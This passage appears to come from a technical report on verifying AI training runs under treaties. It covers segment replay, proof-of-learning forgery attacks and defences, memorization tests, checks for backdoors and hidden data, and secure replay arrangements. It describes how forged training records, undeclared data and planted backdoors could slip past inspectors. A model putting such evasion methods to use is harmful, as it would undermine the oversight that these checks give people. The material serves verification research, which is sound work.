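Here A measures how much better the rollout scored than other answers to the same problem, and r is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the earlier weights. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far one batch can change the model. INTELLECT-2 set ε to 0.2. If A is positive and r rises above 1.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient, so a rounding difference that moves r from 1.1999 to 1.2001 removes the token's contribution. An inspector who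 uses a tolerance has to calibrate it on reinforcement learning segments to allow for these jumps.

The record also has to identify the software that computed the earlier probability. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, in a test on a model with 7 billion weights, the probabilities from the sampling and scoring software differed by more than 5 percent on 11.5 percent of tokens.

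Developers don't train on every rollout. Jaghouar and colleagues discarded problems on which all the answers got the same score, since these teach the model nothing, and kept sampling until they had a full batch. The developer should commit to the discarded rollouts too. Otherwise it could discard any rollouts it chose, and the inspector couldn't count the computation used to generate them. In INTELLECT-2, generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the weights, so a declaration that counted only the updates would leave out over 80 percent of the total.

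INTELLECT-2 did not test how to catch a false update, because its organizers ran the updates on their own trusted cluster. States checking each other under an agreement could not assume that the updates ran on a trusted cluster.

### Tools and outside environments

Many models now learn to use tools, for example by searching the web or running code. Each tool's reply becomes part of the text that the model reads next. *T1* (2026), a report on training a model to work in a computer terminal, describes a record that contains the exact tokens the model produced, because converting the text back into tokens can divide it differently. The record also includes the tool replies, marked so that the trainer doesn't teach the model to write them.

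During replay, the inspector can feed the tool's recorded reply to the model instead of calling the tool again. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) lets users commit to tool outputs with a Merkle root, along with the chip type, software version and seed, so that others can repeat a request exactly. The system covers the use of finished models, not training.

Alimoğlu (2026) points out in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* that replaying a recorded reply can't show that the outside event it describes happened. If a developer claims that a web search returned a page of hacking code, the replay will pass whether or not the search did. Inspectors can rerun a code interpreter if the developer has committed to its software and files, but a live website may have changed. Taps on the data center's outside connections could show that the reply came from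 outside, though not that an independent website sent it.

Comparing the meaning of two answers instead of their exact text is a poor substitute for exact replay. In a small question-answering test, Alimoğlu used a fixed similarity threshold that accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 answers to different questions. But it accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the same question. Running the model more times didn't help, because the fabricated answers were similar enough to meet the threshold.

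Longer tasks with many tool calls remain largely untested. Xin and colleagues leave them to future work, and their exact results come from single answers to math problems.

### Sparse models

A sparse model, or mixture of experts, divides many of its layers into groups of weights called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion for each token.

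Rounding causes more trouble in sparse models than in dense ones, where a tiny difference in one layer usually remains small in the next. In a sparse model, that difference can reverse the order of two experts' nearly equal scores and send the token to a different expert, whose output may be quite different. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that this amplifies the original difference, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of training software, notes that it can happen separately at every layer and for every token. An honest replay could therefore fail a tolerance that works well for dense models.

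Developers already have a partial solution for reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a method that records which experts the model used while writing a rollout and makes the trainer use the same ones. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this the most important change specific to sparse models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. *Miles v0.1* extends the method to multi-turn conversations.

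The same record could help an inspector replay pre-training. *Miles v0.1* uses four bytes to store each choice of expert. A model with 60 sparse layers that picks eight experts per layer would need 1,920 bytes per token. For 15.6 trillion tokens, as in the Llama example, the record would take up 30 PB and require about $1.2 million of hard disks. One byte per choice is enough for up to 256 experts and would reduce the record to 7.5 PB.

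However, the inspector can't accept the recorded choices without checking them, since a dishonest developer could send tokens to whichever experts it liked. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to the choices at every step, fix a rule for ties, and prove that the chosen experts had the highest scores. In an ordinary replay, the inspector could recalculate the scores and accept a recorded choice that differs from the recalculated one only when the experts' scores are nearly tied, though this rule would need testing.

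Exact replay would make it unnecessary. Both Detent and the matching software in the mismatch study worked on a sparse model with 30 billion weights, but only for reinforcement learning. The pre-training tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues used a dense model. Kimi K2 has over 30 times as many weights as the sparse model.

### Several sites and asynchronous updates

When computers don't wait for one another, timing affects the result. INTELLECT-2 took 14 minutes on average to send new weights to its contributors, who meanwhile kept generating rollouts with older ones, so training used rollouts from weights at least two steps out of date. In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, Jaghouar and colleagues found that delays of up to four steps did no visible harm to training.

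Replay requires each rollout to include the number of the checkpoint that generated it. The developer also has to log which rollouts entered each batch and in what order, because this depended on the speed of contributors' machines and connections. The inspector can't recreate that timing but can follow the log. A dishonest developer might still discard unwanted rollouts and claim they arrived too late, so the developer should commit to late arrivals as well.

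Pre-training can also run at several sites. In DiLoCo, a method that Jaghouar and colleagues discuss, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. They say such techniques can reduce communication by up to a factor of 100. DiLoCo should suit partial replay fairly well, because each site's work between exchanges is self-contained. An inspector can replay one site alone and then recalculate the combination. The developer would have to keep checkpoints from every site, which multiplies the storage needed. If the sites instead apply one another's updates as they arrive, the log has to record where each update falls in the order in which they were applied.

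A training run is harder to witness when it spans several sites. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assumes that inspectors can observe every link between servers, but different companies or governments may control parts of the network. The sites' clocks may also disagree, and one site may send false hashes. The researchers list these as open problems and haven't tested a solution.

### Models built on other models

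Many training runs start from an existing model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which was built on Qwen 2.5 and had already gone through reinforcement learning. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, QwQ-32B scored 76.6 percent and INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 percent, so even a perfect replay of the INTELLECT-2 run would account for only about two points of its score.

Inspectors therefore need a chain of records. The hash of a run's first checkpoint should match the hash of an earlier run's final checkpoint, and so on back to random weights, which inspectors can verify with Shavit's short-seed rule. They can then add up the compute over the whole chain. They don't have to replay the early runs each time, because a model that has already passed inspection can serve as the starting point.

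The chain of checkpoints can also branch, because a run may depend on other models. Reinforcement learning often uses a frozen reference model to keep the new one from drifting too far, and sometimes another model to score the answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose linking the records of both to the chain. Models can also be used to select the training data, as when Jaghouar and colleagues used one with 7 billion weights to remove problems that were too easy or too hard. An inspector who wants to check that selection also needs that model's weights and outputs.

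A developer may have no training record for a model it didn't train. It can hash weights downloaded from the internet, but it can't supply the checkpoints that led to them. An agreement could list known public models by hash and assign each an amount of compute, such as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. That would work for a compute ceiling but not for a rule about training data. For such a rule, the agreement would have to ban further training of undocumented models or accept that their early history is unknown.

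Cankaya suggests that states might, for example, require developers to commit to every checkpoint and its intermediate training data with at least one independent body. This would create the necessary chains of records for future models. So far, such chains have only been proposed, and each published replay test covers a single run.

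## False training records and the tests that catch them

Replaying randomly chosen segments has a known chance of catching any that the developer never computed, but it helps less against a record built to pass replay. Baker and colleagues therefore have inspectors check for two properties, which they call faithfulness and uniqueness. A record is faithful if running the declared training produces the declared results, which inspectors test by replaying a sample. It is unique if making a faithful record without doing that training is practically impossible. Replay alone can't establish uniqueness, so inspectors need further tests.

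### What counts as a spoof

Jia and colleagues define a dishonest spoof as a record that passes the check but took less work to produce than honest training. They write this as E[C_A] < E[C_T], where C_A is the forger's work, C_T is the honest trainer's work and E is the average over the random choices in training. A thief who copies a model and then repeats all the training to get a record has not made a dishonest spoof, because the theft saved no work.

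The definition covers four kinds of forgery:

- an exact copy of the owner's record
- a different record of training that really does lead to the same weights
- a record that describes no real training but passes anyway
- a real record for a slightly altered model that performs as well as the original.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take a lot of computation. The forger already has the final weights and needs a series of checkpoints that leads to them from a random initialization. It can build that series backwards from the final weights or forwards from the initialization.

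To work backwards, the forger has to find weights from which one training step leads to the weights it already has. No known formula gives the answer for a deep network, so the forger must try candidates, and testing each one takes at least one gradient computation, the same as an honest step. Larger backward steps would shorten the path, but when the researchers tried them on a small network that reads handwritten digits, the errors grew quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. The path also has to end at weights that look randomly initialized. When the researchers reversed 50 steps of training on two image classifiers, the resulting weights failed the test for random starting weights.

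Working forwards, the forger might train a new model briefly and then join its record to one that starts from the stolen weights. In tests, the jump in the weights at the join was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, which is why the inspector replays the largest changes. The forger could also add a term to the loss that pulls the weights toward the stolen model, but that term would have to appear in the declared settings.

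This makes two obvious strategies look unattractive but doesn't rule out others. Jia and colleagues conjectured that working backwards always takes as much computation as training, but they couldn't prove it.

### How the argument fared

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found forgeries that take less compute in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. The check relies on the assumption that if training on some data moves the weights from one declared checkpoint to the next, the developer got there by training on that data. They showed that this assumption fails when the forger can alter the data, as Jia and colleagues had allowed. By making changes to the images that were too small to see, they got invented checkpoints to pass replay.

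They tested the two networks from the original experiments, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, and a ResNet-18 trained on ten categories from the ImageNet collection. If the forger's time grows in proportion to the length of the false record, their results imply that the fastest forgeries that pass would take about 17 percent of honest training time for ResNet-20, 38 percent for ResNet-50 and 3 percent for ResNet-18. The forgeries also worked with images that the honest trainer had never used, so comparing the two datasets wouldn't expose them.

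Zhang and colleagues proposed that the inspector use a tighter tolerance late in training, when errors in honest runs shrink, but they expected forgers to adapt. They also proposed a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, which would be secure, but they thought it would take far too much computing power.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues report that Zhang's forgeries depended on a lax check, with checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When they made both the spacing and the tolerance ten times smaller for ResNet-50, the forgery method stopped working. They point out that the inspector, not the forger, should choose the spacing. This helps less with large models, where storage costs make segments of about 120 steps attractive.

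Fang and colleagues then found forgeries of their own that worked at any spacing, using the same two networks as Jia and colleagues. Two assumptions failed:

- **One fixed tolerance suits the whole run.** Their false records stayed well within the limit even when the inspector replayed every segment. Making one took less computation per checkpoint than running a single batch through the model, while an honest 100-step segment takes about 300 times that much.
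- **The largest changes represent the rest.** When the inspector replayed the five largest changes in each pass through the data, the forger could always control which ones these were.

Random draws deal with the second weakness. For the first, Fang and colleagues compare the error with the distance the weights moved. If g is the declared change in the weights over a segment and g′ is the replayed change, the segment passes only if

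‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, this test stopped every attack known at the time. It also keeps the directions of the two changes within 60 degrees of each other. But it still allows an error almost as large as the movement, so an inspector should use a smaller α wherever honest replays would still pass.

Later schemes changed either the goal or what is compared. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes a rational attacker, so it aims to make cheating not worthwhile rather than impossible. This is better suited to deterring someone who cheats to save computing time than a state hiding a forbidden model. *OVIG*, the 2026 scheme that compares gradients, withstood a cheater that knew the scheme's limits, but only in tests of fine-tuning.

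### Why nobody has proved the check secure

Fang and colleagues trace the difficulty to three things that a proof would need and that nobody can yet supply.

A proof needs an exact account of the noise in honest training. There is provably a tightest tolerance for any share of honest steps the inspector wants to accept. But to calculate it, the inspector would have to know how the noise behaves at every step, which depends on the hardware, the software and the current weights. Bit-for-bit deterministic training would avoid the problem by removing the noise.

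If the inspector replays only some segments, a proof also requires that all the others must be valid if those are. Nobody knows how to choose such a set, and random sampling gives only a chance of catching an invalid segment.

The hardest requirement is that knowing the final weights must not reduce the compute needed to find a valid training path to them. Training a deep network can end at many different sets of weights, with many paths to each, and no theory establishes whether a shortcut exists. Deterministic training doesn't rule one out, because a shortcut would consist of genuine training steps that replay perfectly.

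The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Honestly repeating a training run produces a model far from the original, so a forger has to steer the new model toward the known one. Fang and colleagues tried to do this by reordering the training images. No single image moved the new model any closer, whether it was untrained or had already trained for 200 passes through the data. Made-up data didn't work either. Fang and colleagues believe that no efficient method exists, but expect that advances in learning theory could produce one.

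### Why a treaty is the harder case

A developer hiding a forbidden run starts from the true record, so it only needs to change the incriminating parts, and it may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than the original run took. Jia and colleagues' definition of a spoof excludes false records that take more compute to produce than training did.

Shavit therefore sets a stronger requirement, called proof-of-training-transcript. It involves a procedure R, which the developer follows when training and reporting, and a procedure V, with which the inspector accepts or rejects the record. The true record is T = {M, D, W}, made up of the settings, the ordered data and the checkpoints, and W_t is the set of weights that the run produced. Two conditions must hold:

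1. V accepts a true record almost every time: Pr[V(T, W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
2. No forging method A that runs in less than time F can turn the true record into a false one for which Pr[V(A(T), W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₂.

A record T′ = {M′, D′, W′} counts as false only if it differs substantially from the true one, meaning that at least δ₃ training examples were added or removed (d₁(D, D′) ≥ δ₃) or the settings differ by at least δ₄ (d₂(M, M′) ≥ δ₄). If V takes at most time J, Shavit calls the pair J-efficient and F-hard. The inspector wants J to be small and F to be so large that forging isn't worthwhile.

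If δ₂ is small, the second condition excludes only forgers who succeed nearly every time. To exclude every forger with more than a 5 percent chance of passing, δ₂ has to be 0.95. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses a stricter form of the condition for the narrower problem of proving which data went into a model. It requires the inspector to reject every false record with high probability, whatever feasible method the forger used.

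If chips log hashes of the weights in their memory, each hash covers only a piece of the model, so a forger could try to build a different model around that piece. Shavit expects this to be about as hard as forging a complete record, because the invented parts would need a plausible training history that also produces the right inputs for the genuine part. Shavit offers this as an intuition, without a proof.

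Baker and colleagues think inspectors could reduce the forger's advantage by accounting for nearly all of a country's large-scale computing. If none of that computing went into making a false record, the forger could have used only the small remainder. They suggest that the remainder might be no more than the declared run would have taken. That limit would bring the problem closer to the one Jia and colleagues studied, though the cheating developer still has the true record to work from. The approach also relies on unproven measurements of chip use.

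### A fixed start and a fixed order of data

If the developer can choose the starting weights, it can choose ones that fit a false training history. In the extreme case, it could declare the finished model to be the random start and report no training. Statistical tests of randomness would catch this but can miss subtler choices, which Zhang and colleagues exploited. Shavit's short-seed rule removes most of the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights.

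Choi and colleagues go further and derive the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example gives a new seed and a completely different order. While making doctored examples to steer training, a developer therefore can't know when the model will see them or what its weights will be by then.

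The free number lets a developer repeat an experiment with different random choices. It allows about four billion seeds, far too few for a developer to expect to find starting weights that happen to lead to a chosen model. A rival who doesn't have the data can't find the starting weights by trying all four billion values of the free number.

Fang and colleagues note that if the developer also has to commit to the data beforehand, a forger must prepare the data for the entire false record, not just for the segments the inspector draws.

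These measures seem to block the known methods of steering training with chosen data, which is why Baker and colleagues call them powerful. Choi and colleagues argue that finding a suitable false start would be infeasible, but they assume the hash function is perfectly random and leave a more realistic version of the argument to later work.

The rule also restricts how developers train. Meta changed its data mix while training Llama 3, and under this rule it would have needed a new seed for each new set of data. Choi and colleagues allow this if each set is large enough that the developer can't search through its possible orderings. The rule can't cover reinforcement learning, because its data doesn't exist in advance.

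A fixed order does not reveal training data that the developer leaves out of the record. The inspector has to examine the weights to find it.

### Traces of the data in the weights

A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues use this to check whether a checkpoint came from the declared data. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

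M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

The held-out examples come from the end of the seeded order, so the developer can't pick them. If the record is true, M should rise at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorization of the data used between two consecutive checkpoints peaked at the second checkpoint and then faded. Published checkpoints from the Pythia models, whose developers also released the exact data order, showed the same pattern, more clearly in a model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million.

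The memorization test needs only about 1 percent of the data and no retraining. Choi and colleagues estimate that it would add 1.3 percent to the original training compute, or about $1.3 million for a $100 million run. Replaying 299 of 10,000 segments would cost about $3 million. Unlike replay, the test can cover every segment, so it can find a single false join that a random sample of replayed segments would almost certainly miss. But the checking computer has to load every checkpoint, and in the Llama example 10,000 sets of weights come to 8.1 PB.

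They simulated several kinds of cheating on GPT-2:

| Change to the run or record | What the inspector would see |
|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints that hide the jump | A normal-looking loss curve, but no memory of the declared data |
| Skipping 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data | Too many examples that the model treats as unfamiliar |
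| Adding 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent computer code, to one segment | Normal memorization, but an unusually large change in the weights |

To estimate how much data the developer skipped, the inspector looks at how much M rose during the segment for each example. By definition, 10 percent of the held-out examples fall in the bottom tenth of the held-out range. Examples that the model really trained on rarely fall that low. If the developer skipped half the segment, the skipped half should behave like held-out text, so at least 5 percent of the segment's examples should fall in the bottom tenth. Dividing 5 percent by 10 percent gives 0.5, the share skipped. In general, this ratio gives an upper limit on the skipped share:

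λ = (share of the segment's examples in the bottom tenth) / (share of held-out examples in the bottom tenth) ≥ κ

Here κ is the true share skipped. A ratio of 0.02 means the developer skipped at most about 2 percent. A high ratio doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, but the inspector can use it to choose which segments to replay. In the GPT-2 tests, the ratio consistently separated honest segments from those with even 5 percent of the data missing.

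Secretly added data is a bigger worry under an agreement that bans certain kinds of training, and the memorization test is weakest here because the inspector can't measure memorization of examples it doesn't have. Added data may show up as an unusually large change in the weights, as it did in the GPT-2 tests, where 5 percent of a segment was only about 25 million tokens. But the inspector needs to know how far the weights should have moved, and may have to replay some segments to find out.

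A developer could remove an equal amount of declared data to keep the change in the weights normal, but the test for skipped data should then catch it. If it spread the additions over the whole run, almost any replayed segment would expose them. The tests could miss a developer that adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments. If it tampered with 10 of 10,000 segments, a random sample of 299 would include at least one of them about 26 percent of the time.

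Choi and colleagues report that their tests can also miss a planted backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers) or a small direct edit to the weights, and that a developer might hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. They also note that memorization weakens near the end of training, when the learning rate is usually low. They tested the attacks mostly one at a time, and acknowledge that a combination might defeat tests that catch each attack separately.

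### Checking the code and the data

All these tests assume that the declared program actually trains a model. Baker and colleagues consider a developer that submits a program which appears to train a model but instead copies prepared weights hidden in the training data. A replay would reproduce the declared checkpoints perfectly, because the inspector would be running the same program.

Their answer is to require the program to have the form of gradient descent:

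W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

g(i) = ∇L(f(X(i))), evaluated at the weights W(i)

The model f processes a batch of data X(i), L measures the loss, and g(i) is the gradient. The update rule u can use only the current and earlier gradients, and it must be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of Python. The developer supplies separate functions for the loss, the gradient and the update. The inspector connects them and runs each one in isolation, so that none can read anything it shouldn't. The inspector can also check the gradient by recalculating it with a function known to be correct.

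This form covers the common optimizers, including Adam, and the updates in several reinforcement learning methods. Baker and colleagues describe it as slightly simplified. Many large runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, so the rule would need an extra term. Production code is rarely this simple, so the developer may have to submit a plain version alongside the fast one, and the inspector would check that their results are close enough.

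Under the rule, someone could still try to hide a trick in the model or the loss function, but the inspector would know where to look. The inspector could have an AI model review that code or, for small parts, try to prove mathematically what it does. Baker and colleagues expect this to be easier than finding backdoors in general, because the inspector only has to rule out tricks that affect the declared inputs, not every possible input. They haven't tested the approach on real training code.

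Inspectors also need to examine the data, since it can carry hidden instructions or disguise what a model is learning. Baker and colleagues suggest several checks:

- Compare the frequencies of words or tokens with those expected for that kind of text.
- Ask where a random sample came from, such as a position in a public dataset or a program that generated it.
- Measure how well an existing model predicts the data, since strange material should be harder to predict.
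- Have a capable AI model read it and look for anything suspicious.

Smuggling a large amount of information into the training data should be easy to notice, though a small backdoor would need far less space. Llama 3 uses about 128,000 tokens, so each token in the data can carry 17 bits of information. At that rate, hiding all of Llama 405B's weights would take about 380 billion tokens, or 2.4 percent of the training data, and most of those tokens would look like nonsense.

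Even public data can be compromised, because a state could plant material on websites and wait for developers to collect it. Requiring developers to use old public data would slow this attack, but the model would have less information about recent events. For synthetic data, the inspector would also have to examine the program or model that produced it. These checks can raise false alarms, since honest developers use unusual languages and invent new kinds of data.

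### Tests that the developer doesn't know about

If a developer has to commit to its training record before it knows all the tests, it can't adjust a false record to pass them. Shavit compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of not disclosing all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could keep programs and test them again years later, when methods have improved, so a developer planning a long deception would also have to worry about future tests.

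Keeping a test secret can help, but verification should not depend on it. Fang and colleagues assume that the forger knows the tolerance and how the inspector selects segments, which is the safer assumption when the opponent has an intelligence service. A secret test may also be hard to reuse, because a state accused on the basis of its results will want to know what it measured, and the next forger can then prepare for it. A state might also suspect that an unexplained program running on its data is meant to steal something. Both sides would therefore have to agree in advance on what a secret test may read and how much it may report.

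### Whether any combination is enough

Nobody has shown that any combination of these tests is sufficient. Choi and colleagues say that theirs defeat every attack published against proof-of-learning up to 2023, but they don't claim that new attacks will fail too. Scher and Thiergart set the goal of proving that a record is the only feasible one that leads to the weights logged by the chips, and name replay and memorization tests as ways to approach it. Baker and colleagues list about 15 possible constraints on a record and say it is unclear which of them would rule out false ones. Besides those above, they include:

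- Inspectors could require the developer to reproduce intermediate results, such as gradients or the values inside the network, as well as the weights.
- The loss at successive checkpoints should follow the usual scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with compute and data.
- Most gradients in a sample should differ from one another, since very similar ones might mean that someone designed the data to push the weights in one direction.
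- If the inspector changes part of the data or the method, the results should change as expected.

Adding tests makes forgery harder, because a false record has to pass all of them. For ordinary pre-training, a sensible combination would be to replay randomly chosen segments, tie the seed to committed data, run memorization tests on every segment and restrict the form of the code. Together, these measures cover most of each other's known gaps and use a few percent of the training run's compute. The main remaining gap is that they can miss a small amount of undeclared data in a few segments.

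The evidence for such a set of tests is still thin. The experiments tried attacks and defenses on image classifiers and a language model with 124 million weights. Llama 405B is over 3,000 times larger. The researchers who designed the defenses also chose most of the attacks. Baker and colleagues want companies, intelligence agencies and entrants in public contests to try to break detailed proposals. A useful contest would give attackers a true record, ample computing power and full knowledge of the published tests, since a state that breaks an agreement would have all three.

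## Who sees the weights during a check

Replay and the tests for false records all require a computer to load the developer's real files. For a replay, these include the complete checkpoint from the start of each sampled segment, and a checkpoint from late in the run is nearly the finished model. The developer's risk therefore depends mainly on where that computer is, who controls it and what leaves the room afterwards.

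### Why a small sample doesn't protect the model

Replaying fewer segments saves computing time but hardly reduces what a thief could get. A thief needs only one late checkpoint, and even a small random sample tends to include one. The table uses the Llama example, with 10,000 segments and a cost of $100 million. It shows how much training remains, on average, after the latest checkpoint the developer has to open, and what a thief would pay to finish the run from there.

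| Segments drawn | Share of the run replayed | Training left after the latest opened checkpoint | Cost of finishing the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 17% | $17 million |
| 29 | 0.3% | 3% | $3.3 million |
| 299 | 3% | 0.3% | $0.33 million |

The inspector can't avoid seeing the nearly finished weights by skipping the last tenth of the run, because the developer could then cheat in that part without being caught. And if an agreement limits scores on capability tests, someone still has to load the final weights to run those tests.

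Hashes hide only the checkpoints the inspector doesn't select. The developer has to reveal each selected checkpoint to some machine, along with the training batches, code and settings. Scher and Thiergart think that if states ever need this kind of verification, this information may be among their most sensitive, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons.

Checking a few layers at a time, as Jin and colleagues do, partly avoids the need to load a full checkpoint. Llama 405B has 126 layers, so a machine checking four of them would hold about 3 percent of the checkpoint, or 180 GB. A thief who broke into one check would get only those four layers, while a thief who copied the layers from all 299 checks would get every layer about nine times, though from different moments in the run.

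### Where the replay could take place

The arrangements below run roughly from the most exposed to the least.

| Arrangement | Who could steal the weights | Who could falsify the result | Hardware needed | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors take a copy | Inspectors, or anyone who breaks into their systems | Inspectors | Ordinary chips | For very small models |
| Inspectors watch a replay on the developer's machines | Inspectors who smuggle out a drive | Developer | Nothing new | Could start now |
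| Sealed cluster | Whoever supplied the machines, if they have a hidden way to send data out | Whoever supplied the machines | A small cluster in a guarded building | Not yet |
| Confidential-computing chips | Whoever holds the chips, if they can break the protection | The same party | Chips with special security features | On sale, but not suited to large training runs |
| Paired machines | Inspectors, if their machines get data past the developer's controls | Neither side alone | Two small clusters and inspectable optical parts | Not yet |

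Inspectors' work is easiest when they get a copy of the checkpoints, as in SciCheck. They can repeat a replay on other chips or test the files again years later with better methods. But between rival states, handing over a checkpoint from late in training means handing over the model. Even a neutral agency would be a risky place to keep copies, because a thief could steal several countries' models at once.

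Inspectors who watch a replay at the developer's site don't need a copy of the weights. Scher and Thiergart point out that such access can substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. They suggest that inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Baker and colleagues add that the developer's staff could accompany inspectors at all times, as host countries have done in nuclear arms control for decades. States have accepted intrusive checks before. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what nuclear verification can teach the AI field, Panda (2026) says the checks were extremely intrusive under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles.

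Guards can search an inspector for a drive, but they can't stop the inspector from remembering a learning rate or a training trick. The larger problem is that the developer owns the machines and could rig one to skip the replay, wait a plausible amount of time and return the declared checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that runs. If a state is determined to cheat, a replay on its own machines would be weak evidence that its declaration is true.

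### Sealed clusters

Shavit proposes a sealed cluster for the check. The inspector supplies the hashes, the developer supplies the files, and the cluster outputs only a pass or a failure. It has no permanent storage, so switching it off erases the files. A trusted third party could run it, or the inspector and developer could oversee it together. Shavit suggests building a separate cluster for each type of chip to avoid compatibility problems.

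Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector provide, guard and operate the computers while the developer controls the room around them. This is sensible because the inspector mainly worries about a false result and the developer about a leak. The developer can block cables, line the room with metal to stop radio signals, watch what appears on the screens and search everyone who leaves. Someone might still bribe a guard, but the developer already takes that risk in its own data centers.

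The inspector wants to use the same type of chip as the developer, so that the replay matches closely, but may suspect that the developer's country has tampered with that type. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer convert its code to run on chips the inspector trusts, then checking that the results roughly agree. Simulating the developer's chips in software would be more exact but far too slow for whole segments. An expert they interviewed estimated an overhead of about 10,000 times compared with running the real chip.

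Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that partial replay in a mutually trusted data center was one to five years away. They thought it might require new AI hardware or very strict security measures. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed trusted clusters among the things states would have to build.

### Chips that protect their own memory

Confidential computing uses chips that isolate and encrypt the memory a program works in, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Baker and colleagues explain how two parties could share such a machine. Each party encrypts its files so that only one agreed program on that hardware can open them, and both can read the program beforehand. The chip runs the program and signs the result.

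The signature comes from a key in the hardware and covers a hash of the software the machine started with. The recipient compares that hash with the expected one and checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. This shows which program ran, but not that the program keeps data confidential, because, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out, software in a protected environment can still write to a disk or a network. Someone also has to establish that the program releases only the agreed result.

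The protection slows computation only slightly, at least when a finished model answers questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives an overhead of less than 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used the technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy software.

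According to the survey, however, chip makers achieved this speed partly by giving up resistance to physical attack. Their commercial products rely on a cloud company to guard the machines, but under an agreement the party guarding them may be the one that wants to break in. The products' record against other attacks is also mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. A hardware flaw usually remains for the life of the chip.

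Scale is another limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, judged current versions typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running models with several terabytes of weights. Jin and colleagues' layer-by-layer checks would fit within these limits, but their analysis does not cover attacks on the secure processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful, describing the gap between today's commercial protection and protection that would withstand a state with physical access as substantial but narrowing.

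The location of the chips determines who gains by breaking their security. At the developer's site, the developer could extract the signing key and forge passing results, but the weights would stay on site. At the inspector's site, the inspector could read the weights. Confidential computing would therefore be most useful as an extra barrier inside a sealed cluster, where both sides can watch for tampering.

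### Paired machines

Cankaya gives up on finding a machine that both sides trust. In this design, each side brings computers that it trusts itself, both sets repeat the same computation, and the two sides compare the results before releasing anything. The machines stand in a sealed room inside the developer's facility, and Cankaya requires that no confidential data leave it, even in encrypted form. For training, a check could go like this:

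1. The inspector sends the hashes of the drawn files into the room over a one-way optical link.
2. The developer supplies the files, and each side's equipment checks them against the hashes.
3. Each side replays the segments separately.
4. The two sides compare their results.
5. The agreed result leaves over the same kind of filtered and cross-checked optical link that Cankaya proposes for network taps.

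Each side still needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated for even their owner to trust completely. Cankaya therefore splits each side's equipment into a very simple controller, which its owner can examine thoroughly, and ordinary AI chips that do the heavy computation. The controller gives the chips the starting files but withholds the declared result, and makes the final comparison itself. A compromised chip then has to do the calculation to pass, because it can't simply return the declared result. This also lets an inspector use the same type of chip as the developer.

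The chips replaying a segment should not receive its declared result beforehand. That result is also the starting checkpoint of the next segment, so the order of replay matters when the inspector draws two neighboring segments. If the inspector draws 299 of 10,000 segments, there will be about nine such pairs. The controller should replay the earlier segment of each pair first.

Neither side can produce a false pass alone, but either can cause a dispute by making its own machines disagree. The agreement would therefore need a way to find out whose machines were wrong. Rounding could also make honest machines disagree, so the design depends on exact replay.

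The inspector's machines hold the weights during the check, and they might leak data through radio signals or power cables. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could be serious, but expects the room to be easy to guard because it might contain only three racks of servers. A full training check would need more space. Replaying 299 segments of 120 steps takes 33,000 H100-days on each side, so two clusters of 1,000 chips each would take about a month. Running the replay on both sides would cost about $6 million instead of $3 million. The developer would probably insist on wiping or destroying the inspector's machines afterwards.

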